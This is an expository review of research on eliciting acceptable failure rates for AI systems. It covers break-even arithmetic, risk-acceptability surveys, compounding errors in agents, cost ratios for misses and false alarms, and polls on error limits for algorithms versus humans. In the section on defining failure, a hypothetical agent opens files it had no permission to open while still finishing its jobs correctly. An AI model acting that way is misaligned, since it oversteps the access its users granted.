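# How well people can state the reliability they want from AI systems

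## What a reliability target is and why people are asked for one

A reliability target is the highest failure rate at which people may use a system, along with what counts as a failure, the unit of use and the conditions. Anyone who lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as sending messages or changing records on a user's behalf) act alone sets one, knowingly or not. Ascend (2026), which sells software for governing such agents, gives customers a settings page that controls when an action goes ahead automatically and when it waits for human approval. A change applies to every agent in the organisation at once. In its draft documentation, Ascend tells administrators to check first that the change fits "your risk tolerance", so they have to know what that tolerance is. Developers face the same choice earlier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI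 Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and developers can place equally capable agents at different levels.

The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system produces a defined failure, or the number of such failures per stated amount of use. The unit of use may be a step, a task, a mile, a person or a year. The unit matters because a low failure rate per step can mean a much higher one per job. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of failing at each step, and any failed step spoils the job, it will spoil about 18% of twenty-step jobs.

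Aviation has used reliability targets for decades. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. They looked for an equivalent in the main legal frameworks for AI, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and found that none puts acceptable risk into numbers. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, which they call a normative act, and that engineers then test systems against it statistically. Testing can show how often a system fails, but how bad the failures are and what the successes are worth depend on the people who live with both, which is the main reason for asking them what reliability they want. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person's preference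 or judgement as a number.

### The break-even failure rate

Arithmetic supplies a benchmark for the answer. Suppose that a success brings a benefit b and a failure costs h, both compared with not using the system, and that the system fails with probability p. Each use then yields, on average, (1 − p)b − ph. Use pays, or at least breaks even, as long as this is not negative, and rearranging gives

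p ≤ b / (b + h).

Suppose an agent saves its user 20 minutes when it succeeds and wastes 180 when it fails, because the user has to find the mistake and undo it. The limit on its failure rate is 20/200, or 10%. Over 100 tasks at that rate, 90 successes save 1,800 minutes and 10 failures waste 1,800. If the same agent does a job in which a failure wastes 3,000 minutes, for example by deleting records that take fifty hours to rebuild, the limit falls to 20/3,020, about 0.7%, or one failure in 151 tasks. A user who tolerated a 5% failure rate on both jobs would, on average, gain 10 minutes per task on the first and lose 131 on the second.

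When h is much larger than b, the limit is close to b/h, so a failure ten times as bad calls for a failure rate about a tenth as high. The formula also gives the harm implied by a stated limit. If someone would accept at most one failure in a million from the 20-minute agent, and means this as a break-even point, they imply that a failure is 999,999 times as bad as a success is good, which is equivalent to losing about 38 years. That may be reasonable if the failure is a death, but not if it is a misfiled expense claim.

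The limit is a form of maximum acceptable risk, a term from medical research for the highest added risk a person would take in exchange for a stated benefit. It is a ceiling, so a person can accept it and still want the system to fail less often. It also holds only under some fairly strong assumptions. It assumes that there are only two outcomes and that both can be measured in the same unit, which is easy when both are in minutes but hard when one is in minutes and the other is an injury. It also assumes that the same person bears the gains and the losses, that the probability of failure is known and is the same for every task, and that only averages matter. Suppose a user loses 30 minutes in nine out of ten failures and 1,530 minutes in the tenth. The average loss is still 180 minutes and the limit is still 10%, but a user who could not absorb the largest loss has good reason to ask for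 a lower limit.

The formula's least obvious assumption is that the alternative to using the agent is not using it. An administrator deciding whether to allow automatic approval is instead comparing an agent that acts alone with one that waits for a check. Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes, catches every failure before it does harm, and leaves the user to do the failed task by hand. Compared with the checked version, acting alone then saves 2 minutes when the agent is right and loses 178 minutes when it is wrong. The limit becomes 2/180, or about 1.1%. The same user can therefore coherently accept a 10% failure rate from the agent but insist on about 1% before letting it work unsupervised, and could give either number in answer to a question that doesn't state the alternative.

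### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

The search for such a number is older than AI. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* called the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find it from revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour shows they accept, rather than stated preference, which is what they say they would accept or choose. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he assumed that society had by trial and error reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of any established activity. Accident records and economic data would then show that balance.

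Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and estimated the risks and benefits of several voluntary and involuntary activities. He drew three tentative conclusions. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made about eight times the risk acceptable. The public would accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. And people seemed to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

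Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the same data in *Revealed Preferences* and could not reproduce the law. Only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, and when they subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work, the relation between risk and wage became nearly linear. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, the power was about 6, and doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 64. The two fitted lines crossed, which left little support for a fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

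The involuntary line was weak in any case. It was based on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had assigned it no benefit. Otway and Cohen dropped that point and fitted the other three, but warned that any single point can greatly change a fit to so few. The points themselves were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, but Otway and Cohen showed that a different, equally defensible method gave about $100.

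Better data would have helped with some of this, but it would not have answered Otway and Cohen's more general objection that accident records reflect the risks people actually ran rather than the risks they thought they were running. People may also have taken those risks for reasons unrelated to safety. Starr had noted that car travel spread as it became safer, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes had risen about fourfold over the same period, and more people could afford cars.

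The difficulty is even greater for AI systems, because a new system has no long record of use to infer from. Someone has to set the first target before the behaviour exists.

### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so in 1978 they put the question to lay people. Their 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American internet users, keeping as close to the original wording as they could.

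Respondents assessed 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. One group ranked them by benefit to society and another by risk of death. Both groups gave their lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as much risk or benefit. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and wrote down how many times safer it would have to become or how many times riskier it could be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary the risk was, how new it was, and how much dread it aroused. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task", but compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or highway safety.

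The researchers calculated an acceptable level of risk by dividing the perceived risk by the adjustment respondents asked for. In the repeat study, people who had rated risks gave motor vehicles a risk rating of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

In 1978, half of all the judgements were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already found the right balance. The responses partly supported Starr in that acceptable risk rose weakly with perceived benefit, although present risk had little to do with it. The correlation between acceptable risk and perceived benefit was 0.42 among people who had rated risks first and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits first. Voluntariness was one of several influences. Slovic and colleagues also list familiarity,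 control, the potential for catastrophe, fairness and the state of knowledge.

When the study was repeated in 2013, the ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Judgements of acceptability had changed a lot. Respondents now judged that an activity should be safer in only 26% of cases, and that its risk was acceptable in 66%. Acceptable risk was no longer linked to benefit, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. Respondents also agreed less with one another about how much safer things should be. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the risks really had fallen by 2013, and note that the original group was unusually liberal and environmentally minded. It is difficult to say more with samples this small and this different, but judgements of acceptability, which a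 reliability target would need, were less stable than judgements of perceived risk.

Such answers are also hard to use as targets because they are multiples of a present risk, which respondents had scored on a scale with an arbitrary starting point. "Eight times safer" becomes a testable rate only after somebody has measured the present risk per mile or per person.

The second lies in the definition of "acceptable". Respondents had to think of a level of safety beyond which any more would not be worth the cost, which differs from b/(b + h). A commuter who would go on driving even if the roads were several times deadlier can consistently believe that governments should make them several times safer. This may explain part of the gap between the road risk people call acceptable and the risk they live with. In South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*,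 found that the actual rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half of their respondents would accept from human-driven cars. They add that people have to tolerate the higher risk to get the benefits of driving.

### Measuring a preference or constructing one

Starr and his critics disagreed about where to look for the public's acceptable level of risk. Both approaches make most sense if such a level exists, and later work in psychology cast doubt on that. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people faced with an unfamiliar and complicated choice form a preference while they answer, from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than reporting, more or less accurately, one they already had.

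His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the first bet gave 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 in 12 to lose 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 in 12 to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the first bet set a higher minimum selling price for the second. If people chose and priced bets according to a single underlying preference, they should rank the bets the same way both times.

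Economists doubted the method. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections and designed experiments to make the effect go away, but it persisted.

A second result is closer to setting a target. Respondents compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Of those asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers used those values to infer which programme each person would have chosen, and only 4% favoured the one that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the most important feature, here lives, when they choose than when they have to produce a number. If the pattern carries over to AI systems, asking people for a number ("What failure rate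 would you accept?") will yield laxer targets than asking them for a choice ("Would you use this system?").

If people have a preference before they are asked, a target that changes with the question shows measurement error. At least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, and the sensible course is to find the wording that distorts least, or to ask in several ways and correct for known biases. If people construct the preference as they answer, there may be no true figure behind the conflicting answers. The procedure is then part of the target, and whoever publishes the number has to defend how they obtained it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) drew this conclusion in *Valuing Environmental Resources* about surveys that ask people to put a price on clean air or wetlands. They argued that such surveys make unrealistic demands on respondents' thinking, and they wanted survey designers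 to act less like archaeologists uncovering a value and more like architects helping people build one from its parts.

Even on the constructed view, some answers are better than others. Preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent, so preferences can settle with practice. An administrator who watches an agent fail one time in ten gets that practice within weeks. If the agent does one task a day and fails once in 151 tasks, the first failure takes five months on average, and people learn almost nothing from experience about rarer failures. The break-even formula helps because it replaces one unfamiliar judgement, the tolerable failure rate, with two that are easier to check, what a success saves and what a failure loses. For the 20-minute agent, a user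 can time both.

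## Deciding what counts as a failure and which failures are worse

Before users can measure how much time they lose to a failure, they have to decide what counts as one. Suppose an agent takes on 1,000 jobs. It completes 940 correctly, but in 10 of those it opens files it had no permission to open. It hands 50 back to the user because it is unsure how to do them, and gets the other 10 wrong. Someone who counts only wrong results will call this agent 99% reliable. Someone who also counts the unauthorised access will say 98%, and someone who counts the jobs handed back as well will say 93%.

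Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They count a correct result reached through an unauthorised action as a failure, but consider an agent reliable when it notices it can't support an answer and passes the job to a person. Counting these handoffs as reliable would make the agent 98% reliable. A customer who pays for finished jobs could reasonably prefer the 93% figure, which excludes them.

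Lay people can judge cases like these once somebody describes them, but they don't think of every case unprompted. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 US adults with scenarios about a fictional chatbot, drawn from a set of 24 that covered 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that come from developers' earlier choices, such as how to collect and use data. Users can help decide what counts as a failure, but developers and other specialists will have to identify some of the possibilities.

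### Steps, jobs and dependent failures

The unit of use matters just as much, as the twenty-step jobs showed. If a job needs N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 50-step job succeeds 0.99^50, or about 60%, of the time, and a 69-step job succeeds less than half the time. A customer who thinks "99% reliable" describes whole 50-step jobs, when it describes single steps, will expect one failure in 100 jobs and get about 40.

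The calculation also works in reverse. For 95% of 50-step jobs to succeed, each step has to succeed with probability 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%, which is one failure in roughly 975 steps. When the permitted failure rate is small, dividing it by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer. In this case, 5% divided by 50 steps is 0.1% per step.

This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose that steps still fail 1% of the time on average and that any failed step spoils the job. If no job contains more than one failed step, half of all 50-step jobs fail. If the failures are all concentrated in one job out of 100, where every step goes wrong, only 1% of jobs fail. The same failure rate per step can therefore produce a success rate per job anywhere from 50% to 99%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^N as only a baseline, both because failures may not be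 independent and because an agent that notices and repairs an error can still finish the job.

In practice, errors do seem to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding system, running on GPT-4, now an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

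A reliability figure from short tasks can therefore be too optimistic about long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths, and one of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a task four times as long were like four short ones in a row, the model should have completed about 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell less steeply, from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same calculation gives 34%. Part of that difference comes from averaging strong models with weak ones, but applying any single correction would still be risky. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding, the assumption behind this calculation, a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and describes a pattern in which runs either go well or go badly off course.

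The gap between a system's headline performance and the reliability a user wants also depends on how the risk of failure changes during a job. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates agents in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the length of task, in human working time, at which they are predicted to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. It considers its current estimates unreliable above 16 hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that a constant risk of failure per minute could explain such data. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

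Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that fitted curves of the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and a κ below 1 means that the risk appears to fall with time. For leading models, the fitted κ was between 0.6 and 0.9. On those curves, the same 16-hour agent would reach 99% only on tasks of between 50 seconds and 9 minutes. That is a long way to extrapolate, but it shows how little a 50% figure reveals about 99%.

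*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also explains why these curves can't show whether the risk really declines. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. On the first step the average risk is 5.5%. By the twenty-first, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the tasks still running is about 2.2%, although no task has become safer. A similar problem affects the SWE-agent figures, because hard tasks produce more failed edits and are also harder to finish. Repeated runs of the same task can tell the two explanations apart.

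The simplest solution for someone setting a target is to avoid the conversion. People usually care about whole jobs, so both the question and the test should use whole jobs of a stated length.

### Severity and consistency

Even a rate per job leaves out how bad the failures are. Two agents that each fail on 10 jobs in 1,000 are both 99% reliable, but one might make only mistakes that take 5 minutes to fix, for a total of 50 minutes. The other might make nine such mistakes and once delete records that take 3,000 minutes to rebuild, for a total of 3,045 minutes.

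*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a single measure of risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. It scores a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. This makes a severe violation only four times as bad as a minor one, whereas the deletion above was 600 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The researchers chose these weights, which are value judgements. They keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A reliability target can avoid the same problem by setting separate limits for separate classes of failure.

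Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents fail on the same tasks each time. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks has the same average success rate as one with a 10% chance of failing on any task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't predict when the second will fail, and it has only a 59% chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts at a task. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets, covering general assistant work and airline customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and even the strongest models often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. The researchers conclude that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on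 its own.

People seem to want different standards in different settings. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) surveyed 300 adults in the US, UK, Canada and Australia through the online panel Prolific in September 2024. It asked how important it was that AI tools give accurate information or outputs, once for work and once for private life. The comparison uses the 170 people who answered both questions.

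| Answer (170 respondents) | At work | In private life |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely important" | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| "Very" or "extremely important" | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.86 | 3.08 |

The difference between work and private life is large and consistent within individuals, with 29 people giving the top rating only for work and 3 only for private life. It is less clear how far this applies beyond these 170 people, because 43% of the sample dropped out of the comparison. The paper lists about 14% of answers as missing on each question, which could account for the loss of at most 28% of the sample.

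The larger difficulty in setting a reliability target is that no respondent gave a failure rate. The survey left "accurate" undefined, so one respondent may have meant no errors at all and another only no serious ones. One person who answered "extremely important" might accept one error in 100, and another only one in a million. The survey also doesn't separate the likely reasons for the gap. Mistakes at work may cost more, affect more people or be harder to hide from an employer, and each of these would imply a different target. The answers can be used to rank settings by how much accuracy people want, but not to set an acceptable failure rate for any of them.

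### Misses and false alarms

An AI system that flags fraudulent payments, tumours or intruders can fail by missing a real case or by raising a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally. Suppose 10 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent. A system that flags nothing is 99% accurate but useless. A system that flags 59 payments and catches 9 of the frauds misses one fraud and raises 50 false alarms, so it is only 94.9% accurate. But if one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the first system's errors are as bad as 90 false alarms, and the second's are as bad as 59.

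The relative cost of the two errors also determines when a system should raise a flag. Let q be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, because it does harm only if the payment is genuine. Letting it through has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Flagging is at least as good when

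(1 − q) × C_false ≤ q × C_miss,

which rearranges to

q ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The result has the same form as the break-even failure rate b/(b + h). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, if a miss is as bad as nine false alarms. Flagging ten payments that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent produces nine false alarms and prevents one miss on average, so it is as good as flagging none of them.

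This 10% is the cut-off for flagging a single payment, not a failure rate. The number of misses and false alarms also depends on how common fraud is and how well the system distinguishes fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. The cut-off works only if the system's probabilities are right. If 3% of the payments it rates at 10% are actually fraudulent, flagging them produces about 32 false alarms for every fraud caught.

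The formula needs only a ratio, which is an advantage for anyone consulting the public. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) proposes getting that ratio from two questions written for physicians. Physicians rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a patient a necessary treatment, and then how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. A physician who answers 60 and then 30 regards the omission as twice as bad, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is at least that high.

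These questions are quick and don't require anyone to think about probabilities, but the scale limits the answers. If people answer in whole numbers and report some regret about both errors, they can't rate one error as more than 100 times as bad as the other, so the threshold can't fall below about 1%. That may be too high for a cancer test or a pedestrian detector. People also have to use the two scales in the same way, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between their answers. Answers of 90 and 10 give a very different threshold from answers of 90 and 30.

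### Asking lay people to weigh the errors

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, asked people to rate whole systems instead of errors. Their survey describes an application and 16 levels of accuracy for it, which combine four levels of recall with four of precision, each ranging from 50% to 100%. Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The fraud detector above had a recall of 90% and a precision of 15%. The survey expresses accuracy in counts, such as an electricity monitor that recognises 8 out of 10 uses of a clothes dryer and reports 2 more that never happened. For each combination, respondents rate on a seven-point scale whether the accuracy would be acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would use it.

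Kay and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much weight people put on precision, as a number α between 0 and 1. The measure that best matched the ratings was P^α × R^(1−α), where P is precision and R is recall. They surveyed 50 people in two groups. One group rated a home alarm that reacts to strangers by either calling the police or texting the owner. The weight on precision was 0.53 for the police version and 0.42 for the text version, which makes sense because a mistaken call to the police is more trouble than a mistaken text. This difference can change which system scores higher. With the police weight, a system with 50% precision and perfect recall scores 0.69, and one with perfect precision and 50% recall scores 0.72. With the text weight, the first system scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.67.

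The method also comes closer than most to producing a target, because it estimates what share of people would accept a given level of accuracy. A rise of 0.01 in the combined score typically increased the odds of acceptance by about 20%. The method doesn't give the ratio C_miss/C_false, because precision depends on how common real cases are as well as on the system.

The survey's main weakness is that hypothetical ratings predict real ones poorly. Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts they used, whose accuracy the researchers knew, and then some imaginary forecasts. Predictions based on the survey missed the real ratings by 0.93 points on average, compared with 1.09 for guessing the middle rating every time, so the survey added little. People also rated imaginary forecasts more harshly than real ones of the same accuracy, and were more sensitive to differences among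 the imaginary ones. A target taken directly from the hypothetical answers would probably be too strict.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) replaced ratings with choices between pairs of systems. The procedure, metric elicitation, starts with a single classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) and varies its flagging threshold from 0 to 1, which produces systems ranging from one that flags everything to one that flags nothing. For a person with a fixed cost ratio, the systems get steadily better up to some threshold and steadily worse beyond it, so a choice between two neighbours shows on which side the best one lies. The procedure takes five evenly spaced systems, asks the person to choose the better system in each of the four neighbouring pairs, discards half of the range and repeats. The formula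 above then converts the final threshold into the person's cost ratio. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that few comparisons are enough and that the method tolerates some mistaken answers, but they assumed that people could make the comparisons.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try the method on people. Ten participants, all in their twenties and with at least a college education, compared charts of correct and incorrect cancer diagnoses. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrowed each participant's threshold to a range about 0.03 wide. The thresholds ran from 0.359 to 0.031, which means that the most lenient participant treated a missed cancer as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm and the strictest two treated it as 31 times as bad. As a check, participants made 15 more choices between random pairs, and each participant's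 estimated ratio correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of them.

In interviews afterwards, every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence by how much. They found comparing systems easier than naming a ratio, which is the best argument for the method. But it is hard to say how well the method worked. Ali and colleagues had no baseline for their success rate, and many random pairs may have been easy for anyone who cared more about missed cancers. The check also came immediately after the main questions, so it doesn't show that people would give the same answers a week later. The method is also least precise for people who care most about misses. For example, a threshold of 0.031, give or take half the final range, corresponds to any ratio between about 20 and 63.

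A system that recognises many kinds of object needs a measure of how serious each possible confusion is. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) asked the public to judge this for self-driving cars. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people submitted 5,045 proposals. They saw photographs of street scenes with one object highlighted, such as a pedestrian, and used sliders to rate how serious it would be if the car mistook it for something else. The scale ran from 1, as serious as mistaking a car for a bus, to 1,000,000, with each step ten times the last. The study randomly assigned respondents to answer either as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it.

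The outsiders rated mistaking a person for road as about 320,000 times as serious as the car and bus mix-up, and the passengers rated it about 55,000 times as serious. The researchers then applied the average ratings to an image-recognition system. The system normally picks the most probable category, which treats all confusions as equally bad. With the public's ratings, it picked the category with the lowest expected seriousness of error. Its recall for people rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, and its precision fell from 88.2% to 85.5%. Within the braking distance of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the standard system missed 745 people in the test images, compared with 534 using the passengers' ratings and 607 using the outsiders' ratings.

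The outsiders, who had rated overlooking a person as more serious, therefore got a system that overlooked more people. Only relative costs affect the system's decisions, and the outsiders had also given higher costs to mistaking something else for a person, which partly offset their concern for pedestrians. Nobody showed them how their answers would affect the system, and it would be hard to work out from six sliders. Respondents rated the survey's difficulty at 3.04 out of 5 on average, and some complained that they couldn't make sense of the units. It is a serious weakness that someone could follow the instructions carefully and end up with the opposite of what they wanted. Letting respondents see the resulting misses and false alarms, and then revise their costs, would address this.

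People's choices between systems can also fail to match their judgements about errors. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, asked 213 people about systems that predict who needs intensive care, control access to medical devices or detect fraudulent rent payments. Participants clearly distinguished the risks of the different errors. The researchers expected them to prefer systems that spread the most serious error evenly across demographic groups, but found hardly any relation between participants' risk judgements and their preferences. This is only indirect evidence, because the study was about how errors are distributed rather than how many there should be, but it is a reason to ask people both how serious each error is and which system they would choose, and to check whether their answers agree.

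### What to settle before asking for a number

Whoever writes the question has to make several decisions first, because respondents will otherwise make them silently and differently:

- Which events count as failures, including correct results reached by forbidden means, and whether handing a job back counts.
- How serious each class of failure is, in terms people can picture, such as hours lost or injuries. Classes that differ greatly need separate questions.
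- What the rate is counted over. For an agent this should normally be a whole job of a stated length.
- For a system that flags things, how many real cases there are among those it checks, so that people can weigh the expected misses against the expected false alarms.
- Which tasks and users the question covers, which version of the system, and whether a person checks its work. Pan and colleagues note that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once the model, its instructions or its tools change.
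- What people would do without the system, and who would bear the losses if it failed.

For an agent that files expense claims, the question might then be: "The agent files claims without anyone checking them. Each correct one saves you 20 minutes, and each one sent to the wrong account takes you three hours to find and redo. Out of 1,000 claims, how many could it get wrong before you would rather file them all yourself?" These times come from the earlier break-even example, so someone who cares only about time should answer 100.

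## Asking outright for an acceptable error rate

Most researchers who have asked people for an acceptable error rate gave them much less information than the expense-claim question does. They described a system in a sentence or two and asked for a number, without saying what the system saves, what the consequences of a mistake are, or what would happen without the system.

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports the largest such survey, for which interviewers questioned a representative German sample of 3,086 people in person. The survey took place in 2018, according to *Consumers' Beliefs and Trust in Predictive Analytics*, a page from SOEP, the household panel that supplied the sample. The questions covered four predictions: who will fail to pay their debts, who will commit another crime, who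 is suitable for a job, and who lives healthily enough for a lower insurance premium.

The interviewers began with Schufa, an agency whose credit scores help German landlords, lenders and phone companies decide whom to accept. Respondents imagined 100 insolvent people and estimated how many of them Schufa wrongly rated as solvent. The interviewer then asked for a limit: "At most, how many of these 100 people could be mistakenly assessed" as solvent? Two matching questions covered solvent people wrongly rated as insolvent. For the other three predictions, a random half of the respondents answered about computer programs and the rest about human experts, such as personnel managers.

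On average, respondents thought algorithms got about 20% to 30% of cases wrong but would accept only 5% to 7%. The gap was similar for all four predictions.

| What the algorithm predicts | False alarms: estimated minus accepted rate | Misses: estimated minus accepted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to pay debts | 14 points | 14 points |
| Suitability for a job | 17 points | 17 points |
| Healthy living | 17 points | 16 points |
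| Reoffending | 18 points | 21 points |

For credit scoring, respondents accepted false alarms about 58 reliable payers in every 979, or 5.9%, which puts their average estimate at about 20%.

Participants distinguished only slightly between the two kinds of error. For algorithms that predict reoffending, they were slightly less willing to accept a miss than a false alarm. They also accepted fewer misses than false alarms in credit scoring. Rebitschek and colleagues found this puzzling because about 98% of people in Germany pay their debts, and a false alarm is the only error that can happen to them.

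### Comparing the limits with real systems

Measured accuracy was available for Schufa's score and for COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict reoffending. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a system ranks a random true case, such as someone who will default, as riskier than a random person who won't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. Rebitschek and colleagues converted each respondent's two estimates into an approximate AUC by a method equivalent to

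AUC = 1 − (m + f)/2,

where m is the miss rate and f the false alarm rate.

Schufa reports an AUC of 0.81 for its score, and respondents' estimates implied an average of 0.80. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with 45.5% of respondents overestimating the score's accuracy and 33% underestimating it. The COMPAS results support the claim in the paper's title more strongly. COMPAS has an AUC of 0.68, but respondents' estimates implied 0.75, and 61% overestimated its accuracy.

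By the same formula, the average of the two error rates is about 19% for Schufa and 32% for COMPAS. A limit of 6% is about a third of Schufa's error rate and a fifth of COMPAS's. Ignorance of the actual error rates can't be the whole explanation, because people's estimates for Schufa were about right on average and they still wanted far fewer errors.

Respondents were nearly as strict with human experts as with algorithms. Overall, they expected both to make about the same number of errors. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. If only those who met these limits could be used, neither experts nor algorithms could decide whom to hire or release from prison, since respondents believed that both made several times more mistakes than the limits allowed. Somebody has to make those decisions, so the answers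 probably reflect the error rate people would like more than the highest rate they would accept in practice.

### A stricter limit for AI

A small Danish poll found a clearer difference between the error rates people accept from humans and from AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how a hospital radiology department in Copenhagen began using an AI system to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The system misclassified the first patient. At a morning conference in February 2022, the team asked colleagues how often human readers may make mistakes at this task, and then how often AI models may. The 44 staff in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

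This was an informal, voluntary poll in one department, where staff knew more about AI than most. Those present included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and nobody recorded who gave which answer. Everyone answered about humans before AI. The team excluded the answers of a 45th person, who had accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the average for AI to 8.4% and shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. The published figures imply that this smaller gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level (p about 0.07).

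In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and this AI system disagreed with them on 13%. The staff's limit for humans was therefore close to the actual human rate, while their limit for AI was about half the AI's actual rate. A department that enforced both limits could end up switching off the AI and relying on people who make as many mistakes.

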